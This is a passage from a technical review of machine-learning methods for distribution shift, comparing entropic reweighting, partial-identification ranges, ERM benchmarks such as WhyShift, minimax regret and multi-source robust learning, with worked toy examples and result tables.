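
Sutter and colleagues tested the method on classification and inventory control. In a simulated classification problem, five features had a mean of 0.5 in the training data and 0.533 in the test data. The method had a lower average loss than ERM and varied less between runs. It did about as well as importance weighting with the exact weights, and varied less, although it used only a few averages of the test data. The shift suited a tilt, since the true density ratio rose steadily with the sum of the features.

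They also used records of 303 patients to predict heart disease. The training sample was 20 men drawn from the oldest fifth of the male patients, and the known averages, including the share of patients with the disease, came from all 303. At some radii the method misclassified about as many patients as a logistic regression trained on the full dataset, which is impressive for 20 examples. But a user would have to choose the radius without those test results, and cross-validation, which Sutter and colleagues call the usual way to choose it, is unreliable under such a shift.

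In the inventory problem, the learner estimates the long-run cost of one ordering policy from data gathered under another. It knows how often each policy leads to each combination of stock level and order size, but has to learn the costs from the data. The known average is that of the log density ratio, and tilting by the log ratio gives exactly the right distribution, so the tilt involves no guess. At small radii, the estimates were more accurate and less variable than those from importance weighting, with or without a cap on the weights.

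### Matching histograms

Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), the method of Amoukou and colleagues, starts from a full sample of unlabelled test inputs and, by design, reduces it to averages. Matching means alone is not enough. In their example, the test inputs are −2 and +2 and the reweighted training inputs are −1 and +1, each with probability 1/2. Both means are zero, but a threshold rule that separates +2 from everything smaller places half of the test distribution above the threshold and none of the reweighted training distribution.

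If the disagreement between any two models in a class, as a function of the input, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions whose averages are matched, then any two models disagree by the same amount on average on the reweighted and the test inputs. The term d in Ben-David's bound is then zero, and only λ, the error that even the best shared model makes, remains. For linear models with squared loss, matching the averages of all features, their squares and their products is enough. Decision trees would need an average for every region a tree could carve out, which is far too many.

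EPA therefore uses an approximation. It divides each feature and the model's predictions into 10 bins each, then tilts the training data until every bin has the same share as in the test data. In the toy problem, this recovers any mix of the three inputs. It can still miss a change in how two features occur together if the histograms of each feature and of the predictions stay the same.

EPA estimates a model's error in use by averaging its losses on held-out training data with the tilted weights. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error for boosted decision trees on tabular data, under shifts that did serious harm. SEES-C learns the density ratio directly, and the domain classifier method derives weights from a model that separates training from test inputs.

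| Kind of shift | Rise in the model's error | EPA | SEES-C | Domain classifier | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.111 |
| One feature and the labels | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.249 | 0.310 |
| US census data, other states and years | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.167 | not run |

The gaps are large, but the single-feature shifts favour a method that matches each feature's histogram, and the kernel method matched only feature means. The census row is therefore the fairest test, and EPA's advantage there is still about threefold. In milder single-feature and joint shifts, SEES-C was occasionally slightly better. Computing the weights took EPA 4.6 seconds on average, SEES-C 448 seconds and the domain classifier 2.4 seconds.

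To improve a model, EPA adds trees trained on the weighted data. This helped much less. In the same severe range of joint shifts, EPA improved the original model's performance by 6.2%, while adding trees trained on the same data without weights improved it by 4.2%. With labelled test data, the improvement was 49.7%. In most other cases too, the weights added only a percentage point or two for these flexible models. They helped much more with linear models that could not fit the true relation, for which extra training without weights made almost no difference.

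### Is the nearest distribution the most natural one?

Sutter and colleagues call the tilted distribution the "least prejudiced and thus most natural model" of the test distribution. They support this with the conditional limit theorem. If we draw many large batches from the training distribution and keep only those with the known averages, the distribution of a single example from a kept batch approaches the tilted distribution as the batches grow.

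In the toy problem, the kept batches would have 20% nonzero inputs, split evenly between −1 and +1. The theorem describes batches that reach 20% by chance when the data source hasn't changed, and fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ batches of 1,000 would do so. When 20% of test inputs are nonzero, the cause is almost certainly a real change, such as a new clinic or machine, and such a change gives no reason to expect an even split.

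The tilt also depends on which facts about the test data the learner knows. If they concern only the inputs, the tilt leaves the label probabilities at each input unchanged, which amounts to assuming covariate shift. If the only known fact is the share of +1 labels, the tilt reweights whole classes, which amounts to assuming label shift. Take the earlier shift whose inputs fit both explanations, and suppose the true cause is label shift. At x = −1, a learner who knows the input proportions will favour −1, while one who knows the share of +1 labels will correctly favour +1. Both facts are true, so choosing the distribution closest to the training data among those that fit the known facts doesn't guarantee choosing the right one.

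Zellinger (2020) makes the missing assumption explicit in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation*. His bounds show that a classifier with low training error will do well on test data if the samples are large enough, a few moments of the training and test distributions are similar, and both distributions are smooth with nearly the greatest entropy their moments allow.

The alternative is to consider every distribution with the known averages. Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, do this for estimation. They reweight the observed data to match the known averages, find the smallest and largest values the quantity of interest can take, and report that range. For an expected value, finding each bound is a linear programme. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) uses population means in the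 same way and widens the constraints to allow for sampling error.

The table shows such ranges for the toy problem, where the true errors on the main test mix are 0.12 and 0.18.

| What the learner knows or assumes | Best rule: tilt | Best rule: range | "Always +1": tilt | "Always +1": range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs are nonzero | 0.12 | 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0 to 1 |
| Also, 82% of labels are +1 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
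| 20% of inputs are nonzero, and covariate shift | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The first row shows how little one average establishes without further assumptions. The tilt gives the same precise answers in all three rows, so a user who sees only the tilt can't tell which answers come from the evidence.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues compared their ranges with those from a chi-squared ball. Their ranges were better in every setting when both methods used the same averages. In most settings they were narrower even when the ball had the true radius, which no user would know. The researchers also studied over five million medical claims from COVID-19 patients, a sample biased towards people with good access to care or severe illness. They used official totals of hospitalisations and infections for each racial group as the known averages. For every non-white group they studied, the range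 showed a higher risk of hospitalisation than for white patients of similar age and health.

Ranges are less useful when someone has to act and only a few averages are known. Suppose Scarf's merchant, for whom each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 4, has seen normally distributed demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The merchant now expects a recession to cut mean demand by at least 10%, a situation Sutter and colleagues also use as an example. The nearest distribution is normal with mean 90 and the same standard deviation, because tilting a normal distribution by exp(λd), where d is demand, shifts its mean without changing its standard deviation. The best order is then 106.8 units, with an expected cost of 28.

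A merchant who guards against every non-negative demand distribution with a mean of at most 90 should order nothing. The worst-case expected cost is then 360, and it is higher for any positive order because demand may almost always be zero and very rarely be enormous. Ordering nothing is clearly worse than ordering 106.8 units, even though the tilt's assumption about the spread may be wrong. If the recession also doubles the standard deviation to 40, ordering 106.8 units costs 61.5 on average, compared with 56 for the best order. The merchant could also assume that the standard deviation is at most 40 and use Scarf's formula, which gives an order of 120 and guarantees an expected cost of at most 80.

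## What the worst case costs, and when ordinary training does as well

Scarf's merchant ordered no stock because he was guarding against too many distributions. Ordinary training avoids that kind of excessive caution, and on many real datasets it does about as well as methods built for distribution shift.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On most shifts the models fell close to a straight line. R², the share of variation that the line explains, was above 0.99 for four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 and for a rebuilt test set for ImageNet.

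Two of the shifts that followed a line come from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts. The linear fit had an R² of 0.984 for satellite photographs taken years after the training data and scored on the worst region. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, R² was 0.881 among pretrained models and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, tuning a model, training it longer or giving it more data only moved it along the line.

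The line relating models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the shifted one usually lies below the diagonal, so models keep their ranking under the shift but lose accuracy. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports that models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on a rebuilt ImageNet one.

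Their explanation is that a better model is right on nearly every input that a weaker model gets right. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and each is correct wherever the weaker ones are. The second gains 0.1 over the first on one set of inputs, and the third gains another 0.1 on a separate set. If the shift changes the probability of each set by at most a fifth, both gains stay between 0.08 and 0.12, so the middle model's accuracy after the shift is within 0.02 of the line through the other two. Without that limit, the accuracies could become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which is far from a line. For pairs among 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the weaker model was right and the better one wrong was always below 0.09.

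If the ranking of models carries over to shifted data, a learner can choose a model on held-out training data and needs no ambiguity set, which is a strong practical case for ERM. But a robust model would then have to do better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts, and Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising ordinary accuracy is the best way to improve accuracy under shift.

Tabular data show a similar tendency. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 two-class tasks and concludes that improving ordinary accuracy is the most likely way to improve performance under shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine large pretrained tabular models on three of these tasks. Models that scored higher before the shift tended to score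 higher after it, and AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. On loan repayment, however, the two models with the best scores after the shift had only moderate scores before it.

More varied training data sometimes help more than changing the objective. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on the satellite photographs pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others. Loza and colleagues found that pretraining on real tables raised scores but did not reduce losses under shift. That comparison is shaky because they count one model as trained on real data but elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic.

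### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

The straight lines come mostly from image data, where people assign the labels by looking at the input, so p(y|x) changes little. Tables often leave out variables that affect the label, so p(y|x) can change more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the WhyShift benchmark to study this effect in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained 22 methods, with 200 settings each, on census and traffic data, then tested them in other places or years. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a changed p(y|x). The table shows eight of these shifts and the loss in each for a well-tuned XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

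| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
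| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well only in the last two rows, where changes in the inputs account for most of the loss. But changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

This weakens the argument that ordinary accuracy is a good enough guide, but it does not favour the robust methods either. Training over divergence balls and groups did well on three of the seven shifts in the main comparison and poorly on the others, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Tree ensembles did well on six, though they lost as much accuracy as other methods. Results improved markedly, for the tree ensembles as well as the robust methods, when Liu and colleagues chose the settings with labelled data from the new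 place.

One flaw in the comparison is that the robust methods trained neural networks, while the methods for class imbalance and fairness mostly used XGBoost. A revision from August 2025 extends the study to 45 methods and 172 pairs. In it, robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

The largest improvement came from adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs. The loss in the first row was concentrated among college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, and Liu and colleagues suspected that English mattered for these jobs in California but much less in Puerto Rico. With English proficiency included, the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no difference for South Dakota, so this remedy too depends on knowing what changed.

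*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites one report that group training does much worse than ERM on some datasets, and another that it does poorly on many large tasks, possibly because it is sensitive to outliers. It also cites an argument that invariant risk minimisation, which looks for one predictor that works in every training environment, should do no better than ERM in many settings. Earlier sections gave two reasons why robust training may not beat ERM. Hu and colleagues showed that divergence balls often return the ordinary classifier, and the effect of weighting fades in networks that fit every label. Noise is a third reason.

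### Worst-case loss and noisy groups

Suppose a shop has two depots and must quote one delivery time for all orders. Deliveries from depot A always take 2 days. Deliveries from depot B take either 0 or 8 days, equally often, so their mean is 4 and their variance is 16. With squared loss, a quote of θ days has an expected loss of

(θ − 2)² at depot A and (θ − 4)² + 16 at depot B.

Depot B has the larger loss for any quote from 2 to 4 days, so the shop minimises the worst-case loss by quoting 4 days. That quote is best for B, but no quote in that range is worse for A. The shop cannot avoid the loss of 16 at depot B, yet because of it, depot A's loss has no effect on the quote.

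Separate quotes for the two depots would not fully solve the problem. If the shop quotes 4 days for B, the worst-case loss is 16 for any quote at A between −2 and 6 days, so minimizing the worst-case loss gives the shop no reason to quote A's customers the correct 2 days.

The size of the effect depends on how the noise compares with the disagreement between groups. If D is the squared difference between the group means, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, the minimax quote gives depot B's mean a weight of

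1/2 + (σ_B² − σ_A²)/(2D),

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. With equal noise, the shop quotes 3 days. With a variance of 2 at B, the weight is 3/4 and the quote is 3.5 days, which makes both losses 2.25. Once B's variance exceeds A's by D = 4 or more, B's mean gets all the weight.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make the same point with two distributions and two possible predictions. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal chance under the second. Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6 over 0.3, although 0.3 is much closer to the first distribution's mean and only slightly further from the second's.

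### Measuring regret instead of loss

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimax regret optimisation, which chooses the predictor whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest. A predictor's regret under a distribution is its expected loss minus that of the best predictor in the same class for that distribution. In the shop, the regrets are (θ − 2)² and (θ − 4)², so the noise at B cancels and the best quote is 3 days. In their example, the prediction 0.3 has a worst-case regret of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the prediction 0.6.

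In the toy classification problem, suppose the share of +1 labels may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95 and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The minimax rule from the discussion of label shift has an error of 22.2% at every share. That is 1.7 points lower than the ordinary rule's error at a share of 0.2 and about 11 points higher at 0.95.

| Share of +1 labels | Best possible error | Regret of the ordinary rule | Regret of the cautious rule |
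|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.172 |

A rule's regret is always largest at one end of the range, because the best possible error is a concave function of the share. The ordinary rule, learned by ERM, is nearly optimal by this worst-case measure, since no other rule's largest regret is more than 0.001 lower.

The method requires the learner to list the possible test distributions as reweightings of the training data, with no weight above some bound B. Agarwal and Zhang prove that its worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable by a term proportional to B/√n, where n is the sample size. Training repeatedly solves weighted ERM problems, and the computation grows with the number of distributions and with n².

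Minimizing the worst-case regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors and two distributions. The first predictor has losses of 0 and 1 on the two distributions, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third just over 0.5 and 0.4. Minimax regret selects the second, because the third has a slightly larger regret on the first distribution. Minimizing the worst-case loss selects the third, which most people would prefer. The first predictor causes the problem, because regret on the first distribution is measured against its zero loss, even though it is useless on the second.

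### Regret near the training data

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, study worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball and give conditions under which minimising it leads to a decision close or equal to the ERM solution. If the loss is smooth and ERM has a single solution, minimising worst-case regret over a small ball moves the decision away from the ERM solution by an amount that shrinks faster than the radius, whereas minimising worst-case loss typically moves it in proportion to the radius. For strictly convex quadratic losses, and balls that limit the average squared distance moved (or the average of a higher power of the distance), the ERM decision minimises worst-case regret at every radius.

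Estimating a mean shows why. The regret of an estimate θ is (θ − μ)², where μ is the true mean. Within the ball, μ can lie equally far above or below the sample mean, so the sample mean has the smallest worst-case regret.

The result changes when the loss has kinks, as the cost of holding stock does. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, with demand of about 100 and a standard deviation of 10. ERM gives an order of 116.6 papers, and optimizing for the worst case in a ball of radius 10 lowers it to 111.5. The ERM order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the ball, and the difference in profit is larger in those cases than in the cases where it earns less. The smaller order still has the higher guaranteed profit, which is what it was designed for.

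Minimising regret can raise or lower the order in such problems, depending on whether unsold papers or missed sales cost more. The learner needs to choose a distance and a radius, as for any Wasserstein ball. For losses made of several linear pieces, the worst-case loss is tractable, but even evaluating the regret is NP-hard. Fiechtner and Blanchet give a convex approximation for this case.

### Moment violations as a training target

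For squared loss, regret has a form that brings the argument back to moments. Let h₀(x) be the true average label at x. Hastings and colleagues train a predictor h to make the following quantity small in the worst group:

max over f of E[2(Y − h(X))f(X) − f(X)²].

The function f tests for a pattern in the errors. If the errors of h, weighted by f, average to zero, the first term is zero. Completing the square shows that the maximum equals the mean squared distance from h to h₀, provided f can be any function. Label noise does not add to this maximum because Y enters only through an average.

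For a quote of 4 days in the shop, f is a single number c for each depot. At A the average error is −2, so the quantity is −4c − c², which has its maximum, 4, at c = −2. At B the average error is zero, so the maximum is 0. These maxima equal the two regrets.

A minimax risk classifier takes the training moments as given and guards against every distribution that shares them, whereas this method uses moments to look for a predictor whose errors have no systematic pattern in any group. The learner must know the groups and use a class of test functions rich enough to include at least the differences between any two candidate predictors. But it does not have to fit a separate best model for each group, as minimax regret does. Hastings and colleagues report comparable accuracy and shorter training on a dataset of celebrity photographs.

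### Gain over a baseline, with mixtures of sources

Several labelled datasets from different places or periods carry information about how p(y|x) varies. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build an ambiguity set from this. It contains distributions with the observed test inputs and any mixture of the sources' label probabilities. Instead of a loss, they maximise the worst-case gain over always predicting zero,

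E[Y² − (Y − f(X))²].

The noise cancels here as well. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is the weighted average of the source models that lies closest to zero. We can find the weights by solving a small quadratic programme, using only the models' predictions on unlabelled test inputs.

If one source has the relation 2x₁ + x₂ and another has 2x₁ − x₂, with independent inputs of mean zero, the weighted average nearest to zero is 2x₁. The method keeps the effect on which the sources agree and drops the one whose sign changes, which is a sensible default for an unseen source.

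The result depends heavily on the baseline, however. With a baseline of zero, the shop quotes 2 days, the mixture of 2 and 4 nearest to zero, so the quote is now worse for depot B. If the shop had been quoting 3 days and used that as its baseline, it would keep quoting 3.

| Objective | Quote | Loss above the best at A | Loss above the best at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, nine orders in ten from A | 2.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
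| Worst-case loss | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret, or moment violation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case gain over quoting 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The regret criterion treats the two depots evenly here, so the reason to prefer gain is partly computational. Wang and colleagues show that the regret solution is the centre of the smallest ball containing all the allowed mixtures. Finding that centre is NP-hard if the learner restricts the mixtures with general prior knowledge, while the gain problem remains easy to solve.

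Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, apply the mixtures to classification with log loss. Each source enters the objective only through its cross-moments, calculated for the test inputs. For a fixed mixture, the problem is Farnia and Tse's dual, so the solution is the distribution with the greatest conditional entropy among those whose cross-moments equal that mixture of the sources' cross-moments. In a simulated example with two sources, this method had a lower worst-case loss than ERM and group training, with the worst case taken over the same mixtures that the method guards against.

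They also return to plain loss, which brings the noise problem back. If half the labels are positive in one source and 90% in another, and the inputs are uninformative, the first source has the highest entropy, so the learner predicts a 50% chance of a positive label. If the second source is the right one, the log loss of that prediction is 0.37 above the best possible. Predicting 72% would limit the excess to about 0.10 in either case.

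Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, add a Wasserstein ball around the test inputs for cases where few are available. When there is only one labelled dataset, they draw random subsamples from it and treat each as a source. They report substantial gains over other adaptation methods on images of digits and on photographs whose backgrounds mislead the classifier. The subsamples can only represent mixtures of groups already in the data, so this version does not protect against a new relation between inputs and labels.

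All these mixture methods need unlabelled test inputs, and their guarantees require the true label probabilities to be a mixture of the estimated ones. For example, a mixture of mainland states would not cover Puerto Rico if none of those states had Puerto Rico's relation between English and income.

### The reply from the robust side

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail badly on a small group. If it errs half the time on a group that makes up 1% of the data, that group adds only half a percentage point to its overall error. The linear trends that Miller and colleagues found are mostly in overall accuracy, so they don't establish how accurate models are on such groups.

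Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution can also be a poor guide for choosing a model. Camelyon17, a dataset in WILDS, consists of tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, with test samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. The variation persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

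The benchmarks may also not test the shifts that ambiguity sets describe. If p(y|x) changes because of a missing column, a ball around the training data may not contain the new distribution, and a poor result is then weak evidence about how well the ball protects against the shifts inside it. This defends the theory, but the user still has to deal with the missing column.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, object that training for average risk gives no direct control over the risk once the distribution moves, while a ball demands a radius that nobody knows. Their alternative is a target risk τ for the reference data. They then minimise the slope κ in

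risk ≤ τ + κ · KL(class proportions in use, reference proportions),

which must hold for all class proportions. For the ordinary toy rule with a target of 0.2, the slope is about 0.10. If the share of +1 labels falls to 0.2, the divergence is 0.39 and the bound is 0.24, almost exactly the true error of 0.239. Cetinkaya and colleagues use the slope to choose weights for combining pretrained models, and report better results than group training on text datasets with changed classes, topics and dates.

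A learner can also get a worst-case bound without robust training, by training with ERM and then computing the worst-case risk of the result over any set of distributions it considers plausible. In the toy example, the ordinary rule's error under label shift is at most 27.3%, the larger of its two class errors, while the minimax rule's is at most 22.2%. Robust training therefore lowers the bound by about 5 percentage points, which the learner can weigh against the accuracy it gives up elsewhere.

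### Missing tests of moment methods

The large comparisons provide little evidence about the classifiers in this report that use moment constraints. The 2023 version of WhyShift includes methods based on divergence balls and groups, but no minimax risk or robust bias-aware classifiers. It does include logistic regression, which is the minimax predictor for log loss when the input distribution and cross-moments are fixed. Nearly every benchmark already includes this moment method under the name ERM.

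The direct tests are smaller. Farnia and Tse, and Mazuelas and colleagues, drew training and test data from the same source. Liu and Ziebart, and Segovia-Martín and colleagues, mostly created their shifts by sampling small datasets unevenly, except for online posts from different dates. Sutter and colleagues used the records of 303 heart patients. Amoukou and colleagues came closest to a natural shift at scale, with census data from other states and years, but their method reweights the data to the one nearest distribution and does not guard against a set of distributions.

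A fair comparison would run minimax risk classifiers and double weighting on the WhyShift pairs, with the same tuning effort as XGBoost and with labels from the new place kept out of the tuning. Because those labels exist, the researchers could also check whether the test averages fell inside the intervals that define the ambiguity set. Since changes in p(y|x) dominate these data, intervals based on sampling error alone would probably miss some of the test averages, and the guaranteed error would no longer apply. Wider intervals might restore the guarantee but reduce accuracy, by an amount nobody has measured on these shifts.
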